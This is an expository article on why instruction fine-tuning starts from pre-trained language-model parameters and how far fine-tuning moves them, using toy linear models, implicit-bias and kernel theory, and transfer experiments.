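# Why Pre-Trained Parameters Are a Good Starting Point for Instruction Fine-Tuning, and How Far Fine-Tuning Moves Them

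## The argument for starting from pre-trained parameters

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The function's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. A training program runs text through the model, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The learning rate controls the size of each shift. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

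Developers train language models in stages, starting with pre-training, which begins with random parameters and runs over a very large text corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

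Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant trained from the same base model, also had the fact, but it treated the prompt as a question, answering in two sentences and then stopping.

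The first step in turning a base model into an assistant is instruction fine-tuning, which continues training from the base model's parameters on instructions paired with desired responses. It is the most common form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. Most released assistants, including Tülu 3, then go through reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. All the training after the base model is called post-training. There is far less instruction data than pre-training data, yet the tuned model follows instructions that were not in the instruction data. The standard explanation is that fine-tuning starts from pre-trained parameters.

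### The two training objectives

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write both stages as the same kind of problem. Pre-training looks for the parameters θ that make a corpus D as probable as possible, one token at a time:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Every token in every document counts. Fine-tuning splits each sample into an instruction **x** and a response **y**, and counts only the response:

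$$\tilde{\theta} = \arg\max_{\hat{\theta}^{+}} \sum_{(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{tune}}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\hat{\theta}^{+}}(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The plus sign on the pre-trained parameters is a reminder that the search begins there and not at random values. Their sample for the second objective is the sequence "Square this number . 2 . The result is 4 ." The model reads all of it, but the loss covers only the last five tokens. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

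| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square this number . 2 . | not scored | 0 |
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| result | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 3.55 |

The same parameters process every token in the sequence, so an error on "4" can change all of them, even though the instruction is left out of the loss. As Lambert points out, the loss function is the same as in pre-training.

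The starting point can matter only because many parameter settings score about equally well on the fine-tuning objective, and training stops at one it can reach from where it starts. The objective has no term that rewards staying close to the pre-trained parameters, so if training always found the single best setting, it would make no difference where it began.

The size of the fine-tuning dataset varies widely. The chat model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) was fine-tuned on fewer than 100,000 examples. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used about 2.9 million examples after pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model went through supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, which is a very large corpus but only one forty-sixth the size of its pre-training data.

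### The argument in four steps

The textbook version is fairly modest. On Xiao and Zhu's account, pre-training has already given the model general knowledge of language, and fine-tuning activates it. They offer one possible reason why so little data can do this: a base model may already be able to produce the right response to an instruction but give it a low probability, so that a slight adjustment of the parameters is enough. Other authors supply the geometry. Put together, the argument runs:

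1. Many different parameter settings fit a small dataset about equally well.
2. Training on that dataset is short and takes small steps, so it ends at one of the settings near the base model's parameters.
3. Because the parameters have moved so little, the model still behaves as the base model did on inputs that the dataset never covers.
4. The base model already handles language well. A few examples can therefore change how it responds and leave the rest of its ability working on new instructions.

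Counting supports step 1. If a dataset has 100,000 responses of 300 tokens each, it fixes 30 million next-token probabilities. A model with 7 billion parameters has more than 200 parameters for each of those probabilities.

A model with two parameters illustrates the argument. It predicts *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* from two input numbers, *a* and *b*, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 5. Any pair of weights that adds up to 5 fits this example perfectly. Suppose pre-training left the weights at (1, 2), which predict 3. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, raises both weights equally because the two inputs are equal, and it stops at (2, 3). The training example does not constrain the prediction on the new input (1, −1), which stays at −1. If the weights instead start at a random pair such as (6, −4), training ends at (7.5, −2.5). These weights fit the example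 just as well, but they predict 10 on the new input, as the random pair did before training. In both cases the prediction on the new input is determined by the starting weights, and only the pre-trained weights come from earlier training that could make that prediction useful.

Xiao and Zhu trace one form of Step 2 to Erhan and colleagues in 2010, who saw pre-training as a way to reach better solutions and as a regulariser, which restrains a model from fitting its data too closely. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018), a paper on image models, described fine-tuning with early stopping as an implicit bias towards the initial solution and proposed adding an explicit penalty for moving away from it. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) states that gradient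 descent from the pre-trained model implicitly finds solutions close to it. It also gives an upper limit on the distance, for a squared-error loss and a function that varies smoothly near the start. The limit is proportional to the training time and to the base model's initial error on the new data, so it is lower for a base model that already does fairly well on that data. The paper acknowledges that the distance can still be substantial.

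"Short training with small steps" describes some fine-tuning recipes much better than others. Lambert puts the usual learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at one to two orders of magnitude below that of pre-training, and OLMo 2's rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. But Liu and colleagues lowered theirs only from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, and made two passes over their data. Xiao and Zhu warn that extensive tuning on a large dataset can make a model lose earlier knowledge. They recommend early stopping and a smaller learning rate to prevent this, which would be unnecessary if fine-tuning stayed near the starting parameters by itself.

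Step 3 is the most doubtful. The toy model kept its old answer on (1, −1) because that input has nothing in common with the training example. On (2, 1), which overlaps with the training example, the prediction moves from 4 to 7. Real inputs overlap in many ways, and instruction fine-tuning depends on this. The tuned model has to answer unseen instructions that the base model would have continued, so its behaviour on those inputs must change. Preservation can explain why a model tuned on English arithmetic still knows French, but not why it now answers a question in French. For that, the pre-trained parameters must also supply internal features that different instructions share, so that a change made for one instruction carries over to the others.

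### Three claims that evidence can test

People often state the argument in one breath, which hides the fact that it makes three separate claims.

Given the same examples and training procedure, a model that starts from pre-trained parameters should handle new instructions better than one that starts from random or damaged parameters. An experimenter can test this by swapping the starting point. However, a modern base model may already have been trained on the task. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum2 Technical Report*, added instruction data in the second phase of pre-training, and *K2-Horizon* describes training on agent transcripts in the model's chat format during mid-training, a stage that comes before any fine-tuning. If such a model needs only a few fine-tuning examples, that may be partly because it was trained on thousands earlier.

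Another claim is that the solution stays near the starting point. Anyone with both sets of weights can check this by measuring the distance between them. But it could easily be true for an uninteresting reason, since a low enough learning rate keeps any model near its starting point, whether or not it learns anything useful.

The explanation depends on the claim that the fine-tuned model generalises because its parameters stay close to their pre-trained values. This claim could be false even if pre-training helps and fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. Pre-training might help by supplying good features, which would still be useful if the parameters moved a long way, and the small movement might be a by-product of conservative training settings. To test the claim, a researcher has to vary the distance while keeping the fit to the training examples about the same, and see whether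 performance on new instructions changes with distance.

According to *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), how and when a pre-trained start reduces the data that a new task needs "remains poorly understood theoretically". Lambert likes the view that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, but he expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes, as developers devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning.

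### What "near" means

Researchers use at least five measures of how far fine-tuning has moved a model. Four of them compare weights and one compares outputs.

Relative weight change is the size of the update divided by the size of the original weights. Size here means the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A relative change of 0.01 means the update is one hundredth as large as the original weights.

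Cosine similarity measures how closely the old and new weights point in the same direction when each set is laid out as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, reports it alongside relative weight change because each measure misses something. For example, doubling every weight leaves the cosine similarity at 1, although the relative change is 100%.

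The share of weights changed ignores the size of each change, so it can be near 100% even for a tiny update. When Wang compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of 339 tensors (the blocks of numbers in which a model stores its weights) were identical. A tensor counts as changed if even one of its numbers differs.

The rank of the update is the number of independent patterns needed to build the change to a weight matrix. An update of rank 1 is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses less memory, caps the rank in advance, but a low-rank update can still change the weights by a large amount.

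KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token, not their weights. If the base model gives token *k* the probability *p*ₖ and the tuned model gives it *q*ₖ, the divergence is the sum of *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Swapping the models generally changes the value, so a report should state the direction. The value also depends on the prompts the researcher uses.

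A model with four weights is enough to compute all five. It chooses between two tokens, "yes" and "no", based on two input numbers *a* and *b*. The score for "yes" is 3*a* + 0*b*, and the score for "no" is 0*a* + 4*b*. The norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5. Only the gap between the scores affects the probabilities. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, both scores are 12, so each token has a probability of 50%.

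One possible update, A, adds 0.5 to both weights on *b*. Another, B, adds 0.5 to the weight for "no" and subtracts 0.5 from the weight for "yes".

| Measure | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Share of weights changed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rank of the update | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence, base to tuned, at *a* = 4, *b* = 3 | 0 | 0.86 |

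Updates A and B are the same size by every weight measure, including relative weight change. But A raises both scores equally, so it leaves the output unchanged on every input, while B raises the probability of "no" from 50% to 95%. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore zero for A and positive for B.

The disagreement also occurs in real networks and can be extreme. Wang shuffled the order of the 8,960 internal neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The block's outputs stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle neurons, so comparing the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned versions is still informative.

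Step 3 of the argument concerns behaviour, so measuring changes in a model's outputs tests it more directly than measuring changes in its weights. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) compared how well the two measures predicted retained performance at general search in 82 models fine-tuned to search video. Closeness of the outputs to those of the base model correlated with retained performance at 0.92. The size of the weight change correlated at −0.47, which shrank to −0.22, with an interval that included zero, once the analysis controlled for output closeness. These models produce numerical summaries of videos and text rather than next-token probabilities, and the study tested whether they kept old abilities, not whether they learned to follow new instructions. Still, weight changes of about the same size could be harmless or damaging in these models.

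## What theory says about staying near the starting point

The two-parameter example in the previous section did not specify correct answers for new inputs, so it could not show whether a pre-trained start helps. Suppose the correct rule for a new task is 5*a* + 1*b*, so the true weights are (5, 1). Pre-training on a related task left the model at (4, 1). The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 1), whose correct output is 6.

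Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally until they add up to 6, and stops at (3, 3). The error at the pre-trained weights is only 1, so gradient descent starting there stops nearby, at (4.5, 1.5).

| Input | Correct output | Pre-trained model | Trained from zero | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
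| (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The fine-tuned model beats the one trained from zero on every new input, for different reasons. On (1, −1), it gives the same answer as the pre-trained model. On (1, 0), fine-tuning on the training example halves the pre-trained model's error. On (0, 1), the pre-trained model was exactly right, and fine-tuning introduced an error of 0.5. The training example showed that the sum of the two weights was 1 too low, but not which weight was wrong, so gradient descent split the correction equally between them.

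### Why gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

When a linear problem has fewer examples than weights, many weight settings fit the examples perfectly. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why gradient descent with a squared-error loss always reaches the one of these settings closest to where it started.

The gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of that example's input. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and so does the whole path from the start *w*₀ to the end point *w*. Take any other weights *w*′ that also fit. Since *w* and *w*′ make the same prediction on every training input, the difference between them is perpendicular to all of those inputs, and hence to the path. The three points form a right-angled triangle:

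$$\lVert w' - w_0 \rVert^2 = \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert w' - w \rVert^2$$

So *w*′ is always farther from the start than *w*. In the example, gradient descent moved the weights by (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71. The true weights also fit the training example, but they are 1 away from the start.

The formula for the solution also shows how much error remains. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write it as

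$$\gamma = P_{\perp}\,\theta_S + P_{\parallel}\,\theta_T$$

θ<sub>S</sub> stands for the pre-trained weights and θ<sub>T</sub> for the true weights of the new task. *P*<sub>∥</sub> keeps the part of a vector that lies along the training inputs, and *P*<sub>⊥</sub> keeps the rest. The fine-tuned weights γ match the true weights in the directions that the training inputs cover and keep their pre-trained values in all others. In the example, the gap between the true and pre-trained weights is (1, 0). Fine-tuning removes (0.5, 0.5) of it and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Training from zero starts with a gap of (5, 1) and leaves (2, −2), an error four times as long.

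The direction of the gap matters as well as its length. Shachaf and colleagues tested two gaps of equal length in a simulated model with 1,000 weights. One lay in the 50 directions in which the inputs varied most, and the other in the remaining 950. With very few training examples, the first gap led to more error, but that error fell to zero well before the model had 1,000 examples. In their transfer tasks between pairs of handwritten digits, with 15 training examples, an estimate that used direction accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.89), against 68% for squared distance alone.

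Language models differ from this setting in their training method and their loss. Developers usually train them with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Early in training, Adam acts much like a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. If the training input were (2, 1) with the target 11, gradient descent would take the weights from (4, 1) to (4.8, 1.4), while the sign method would take them to (4.67, 1.67), which is slightly farther from the start. Gunasekar and colleagues tried to extend the result to such methods by measuring distance differently, but found counterexamples.

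The loss is a bigger problem, because the negative logarithm used for next-token prediction can keep falling forever as the weights grow, whereas a squared error reaches zero at finite weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that when a linear classifier trains indefinitely on examples it can separate perfectly, the final direction of its weights does not depend on where they started. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the parameters go to infinity, so any finite starting point becomes negligible. Under this kind of loss, a pre-trained start keeps its influence only because training stops, so the argument depends on training being short.

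### From linear models to networks

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Over a short distance, though, any smooth function is almost straight, so close to the pre-trained parameters θ₀ the output on an input *x* is roughly

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient ∇*f* lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Fine-tuning this straight-line version is called linearised fine-tuning. The gradient here plays the role that the input played in the two-parameter model, so the triangle argument applies again. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a linearised network converges to the parameters closest to the initial ones among all those that fit the training data.

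The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the model's gradients for two inputs, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀). It measures how strongly a training step on *x*′ changes the output on *x*. If the model fits a single example *x*′ on which it was wrong by *r*, its output on *x* shifts by *r* × *K*(*x*, *x*′) / *K*(*x*′, *x*′). In the two-parameter model, the kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 1) is 1 and the kernel of (1, 1) with itself is 2, so the prediction for (0, 1) shifts by 0.5, as in the table. The kernel between (1, −1) and (1, 1) is 0, so the prediction for (1, −1) did not change.

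Pre-training sets these gradients, so it determines which other inputs a fine-tuning example will affect. Training on one instruction can change the response to another if their gradients overlap, and can leave it unchanged if they do not. This supplies a step that was missing from the previous section's argument.

The linear approximation works well when the outputs need to change only slightly. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 2, turns an input of 1 into 4. Fitting the linearised model to a target of 4.4 moves both weights to 2.1, and the real network then outputs 4.41. Fitting it to a target of 9 moves them to 3.25, and the real network outputs 10.56.

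*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves that fine-tuning a very wide network stays close to its linearised version and that the gradients hardly change. The theorem assumes that the pre-trained model, given a suitable prompt, would solve the new task perfectly in the limit of infinite width.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They used prompts to turn 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions. After a film review, for example, the model might choose between "great" and "terrible" to complete "It was ___". Training used 16 or 64 examples per class. The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. But on a task that sorted questions by type, where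 the prompt was only a colon, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

Training behaved as the theory describes on 8 of the 14 tasks, but the standard was lenient, since the linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the prompt with a newly added output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been about 3. On a news-classification task the kernel did well, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned model took training outside the linear regime, so linearisation does not always describe the most accurate solution. None of these tasks required the model to write a response.

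Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pre-trained weights. With this penalty, their upper bound on the distance moved levels off during training at 2*LE*/λ, where *E* is the base model's initial error on the new data and *L* is the most the outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights. A large enough λ therefore keeps the weights inside the region where the network is smooth. Their upper bound on the gap between the network and its linearised version still grows with training time, so the approximation is safest for short training.

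They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and judging whether a review is positive (SST-2).

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 89.3% |

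On SST-2, a penalty of λ = 10 cut the distance from the base model by 87% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Good solutions evidently exist close to the base model, but solutions farther away were about as good, so this experiment is little evidence that closeness itself improves generalisation. The test examples also came from the same task as the training examples, so the experiment did not test generalisation to other tasks. Even with this penalty, the linearised model only roughly approximated the real fine-tuned model. The KL divergence between them on SST-2 was 0.43, which is about the gap between being certain of a label and giving it a probability of 65%.

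### A guarantee that depends on distance

Another branch of theory does link closeness to generalisation. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, apply a standard result, the PAC-Bayesian bound. It compares a prior *P*, a probability distribution over parameter settings chosen before seeing the new data, with a distribution *Q* chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

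$$\text{average error on new data} \;\le\; \text{average error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

for *n* training examples and an error measured from 0 to 1. The KL divergence here compares distributions over parameters, unlike the one between next-token probabilities. If *P* and *Q* are bell curves of the same width σ, centred on the weights before and after fine-tuning, it equals the squared distance between those weights divided by 2σ². A shorter move gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a divergence of no more than about 8.

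Song and colleagues argue that pre-training supplies a better prior because it gives low probability to parameters that cannot represent language. Their evidence is indirect. In one layer of a pre-trained RoBERTa-Large, 1% of the weights accounted for 99% of the size of the gradient, a much stronger concentration than in the same model trained from scratch. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning has to search only a small part of the parameter space. The bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover kinds of instruction that are missing from the fine-tuning data.

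### Small movements can still change other outputs

In the two-parameter example, gradient descent made the smallest weight change that fits the training example, but it still made the prediction on (0, 1) wrong. Changing the weights by (1, 0) would also have fitted the training example. That change is larger (1 versus 0.71), but it does not affect the prediction on (0, 1) and happens to give the true weights.

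Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, generalise this observation. Their term "spillover" means the change that fine-tuning causes in outputs on some other set of inputs, measured as half the average squared change. For a linear model their reasoning has three parts:

- To remove an error of size *r* on the training examples, the weights must move by at least *r*/σ, where σ is the most that the training outputs can change per unit of movement.
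- Gradient descent moves only along the gradients of the training examples. The space of those directions is the fine-tuning tangent space.
- Suppose that one unit of movement in any of those directions changes the other outputs by at least γ, as a root mean square. The spillover is then at least ½(γ*r*/σ)².

In the example, *r* is 1 and σ is √2, so the weights must move by at least 0.71. Each unit of that movement changes the output on (0, 1) by 0.71, so the output there changes by 0.5 in total.

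The quantity γ is the tangent-space overlap. Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for non-linear networks, up to a constant factor, if the initial error is small enough to keep training close to the start. The bound therefore applies when the parameters move little, so small movement does not by itself prevent spillover.

They checked the bound on linear models and on a small network with one attention layer, the component that relates tokens to one another. They pre-trained each model on two populations of artificial data, altered the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned on those examples, and measured the change on the other population. With 32 altered examples, the attention network's average change on the other population rose from 0.006 when the populations shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all of them. Penalizing movement away from the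 pre-trained weights kept the model considerably closer to them, but the change on the other population was still large wherever the overlap was large.

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and gradient descent. Because γ describes the least affected direction, the bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Awasthi and colleagues suggest the theorem may explain cases in which narrow fine-tuning changed a language model's behaviour broadly, but they did not test a large language model.

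Spillover can be useful, and instruction fine-tuning relies on it. The improvement in the prediction on (1, 0) from 4 to 4.5 was also spillover. The theorem sets a minimum size for the change but does not show whether the change is an improvement.

A model can forget, or lose earlier abilities, even as its weights get closer to the true weights overall. The two-parameter model started at a distance of 1 from the true weights and ended at 0.71, but its error on (0, 1) rose from 0 to 0.5. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) studies the same effect over a series of tasks that one set of weights could solve together. Each round of training brings the weights closer to that common solution, but for some task orders the forgetting can be arbitrarily severe.

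### Fine-tuning that distorts pre-trained features

Linearised fine-tuning keeps a network's features fixed. When features can change, fine-tuning may damage them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image classifiers, which usually need a new output layer, or head, for each task. The head starts at random values or zero.

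A network with three weights shows the mechanism. It computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and multiplies it by a head *v*. The correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pre-training found the perfect feature, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the head starts at 0. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the target 2.

Training the head alone (linear probing) gives *v* = 2, which is correct on every input. Training all three weights makes *b*₁ and *v* grow together but leaves *b*₂ unchanged, because the training example has *x*₂ = 0. With very small steps, training reaches *b*₁ = 1.60 and *v* = 1.25, whose product is 2, so the network fits the example. On the new input (0, 1), however, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed in only one direction.

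Stopping early would not help, because *v* never rises above 1.25 during training. Staying closer to the start would not help either. Linear probing generalised perfectly even though it moved the three weights a total distance of 2, farther than the 1.39 that full fine-tuning moved them.

Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for larger two-layer linear networks and then tested real networks. On new images of the same kind as the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing averaged 82.9%. On ten test sets of different images, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing averaged 66.2%. Using those different images to choose the stopping point and learning rate narrowed the gap to 61.3% against 67.1%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages, 85.7% on the same kind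 of images and 68.9% on different ones.

The measured distortion was more even than the theory predicts. In one animal dataset, fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The idealised model predicts no change in directions outside the training data. When the head had been trained first, both shifts were about one-twentieth as large.

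Instruction fine-tuning normally keeps the pre-trained output layer, since the task is still to predict the next token. This removes the main cause of distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, a badly aligned output layer. Malladi and colleagues similarly found that the kernel was a worse guide to fine-tuning when the output layer was new. Part of the advantage of a pre-trained start may therefore be that its layers already match one another.

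### Four fine-tuning regimes

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a model that can be solved mathematically even though its features can grow or shrink. In their diagonal linear network, each input number is multiplied by two weights, one in each layer, and their product is its effective weight. After pre-training, they keep the first layer, reset the second, and set up the network so that its output is zero when fine-tuning begins. Pre-training can then help only by leaving some features stronger than others, and so easier to use. The two-parameter model, by contrast, had no features to inherit, only good predictions.

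They prove that, of all the solutions that fit the training data, fine-tuning picks the one that minimises a certain penalty. The penalty's form depends on the sizes of the initial weights, which gives four regimes. "Rich" means that features change during fine-tuning, and "lazy" means that they stay roughly fixed.

| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Solution for the example input (1, 1) with target 6, after pre-training left (4, 1) |
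|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pre-training | As few features as possible, old or new | No preference among pairs from (6, 0) to (0, 6) |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Features that pre-training made strong | (4.8, 1.2) |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Small weights spread over all features | (3, 3) |
| Rich, dependent on pre-training | A few of the features that pre-training made strong | Between the regimes above |

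The lazy, dependent regime minimises the sum of each squared weight divided by the size of its pre-trained value. In the example it ends at (4.8, 1.2), closer to the true weights of (5, 1) than the (4.5, 1.5) that plain gradient descent reached, even though its output started from zero. Good features can evidently be enough without a good starting function. But this advantage depends on the tasks being alike. If the true weights had been (1, 5), the same rule would still have given (4.8, 1.2).

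In the lazy, independent regime, which arises when the initial weights are very large, fine-tuning hardly changes the features and pre-training doesn't affect the result. So, at least in this model, keeping features near their pre-trained values is not enough to benefit from them.

Anguita and colleagues also prove that no choice of initial weights gives both full reliance on pre-trained features and the strongest preference for using few of them. The best compromise depends on the new task. In their simulations, pre-training used 10% of the available features. Starting with a relatively small first layer moves the network towards the rich regimes. This helped when the new task needed only a tenth of those features but hurt when it needed all of them, unless pre-training had learned them imperfectly and fine-tuning had to correct them.

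They then pre-trained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset, fine-tuned it on the other two, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though accuracy did not improve consistently from one setting to the next. Larger weights throughout the network reduced it. Real networks mix features across layers, which a diagonal network cannot do, and the image experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared. The only language-model architecture they tested was a Transformer trained on modular arithmetic, so it remains unknown which regime describes instruction fine-tuning.

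## Experiments that change the starting point

The simplest way to test whether pre-trained parameters matter is to train the same network on the same new task from different starting points. These can be random values or checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during pre-training. Early experiments of this kind used image networks, and later ones used instruction data.

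### Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared training an image classifier from random parameters with training it from parameters pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They tested both on classifying other photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. Starting from the pre-trained parameters led to better results and faster training on all four, with the largest gain on photographs.

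They then trained pairs of models and looked for a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of parameters. The points on that line are the mixtures (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' final weights and λ runs from 0 to 1. There was generally no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the ImageNet weights, and some mixtures did slightly better than either model. Two models trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when both runs began from the same random values. So in these experiments, a shared starting point brought two runs into the same low-loss region only if it was already trained.

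The distances between the weights show a similar pattern:

| New task | Between two fine-tuned models | Between a fine-tuned model and its ImageNet start | Between two models trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

Part of the gap between the first and last columns may reflect how far apart two random starts are. The first two columns are more informative. On photographs, a fine-tuned model ended about 165 from the ImageNet weights. If two runs had moved that far in unrelated directions, the resulting models would be about 233 apart. They were 193 apart, so the runs moved in partly similar directions.

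A pre-trained start could help because the network reuses features such as edges and shapes, or for some cruder reason. To separate these explanations, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images of the new tasks into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave most shapes intact, while single-pixel blocks destroy every shape and texture and preserve only the overall mix of pixel values. As the blocks got smaller, the accuracy advantage of the pre-trained start shrank on photographs and clip art, as feature reuse predicts, but not on line drawings. Training speed depended even less on features. The pre-trained networks learned at a fairly steady pace at every block size, while the randomly initialised ones slowed drastically. Fast fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network is reusing what it learned about content.

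### How much data a pre-trained start is worth

For language models, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of a pre-trained start as an amount of data. They pre-trained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained others of the same size on Python alone. The effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

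$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

*D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of fine-tuning data, and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. For English to Python, the fitted constants are *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1 million characters of Python therefore gets

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times (10^6)^{0.18} \times (10^9)^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 12.0 \times 2{,}630 \approx 600 \text{ million characters}$$

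Pre-training on English is equivalent to 600 times the Python data the model received. With 10 million characters of Python, the equivalent amount grows only to about 910 million characters, or 91 times the fine-tuning data. The formula is a rough guide. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a factor of about 470, whereas Hernandez and colleagues read roughly 1,000 off the measured curves.

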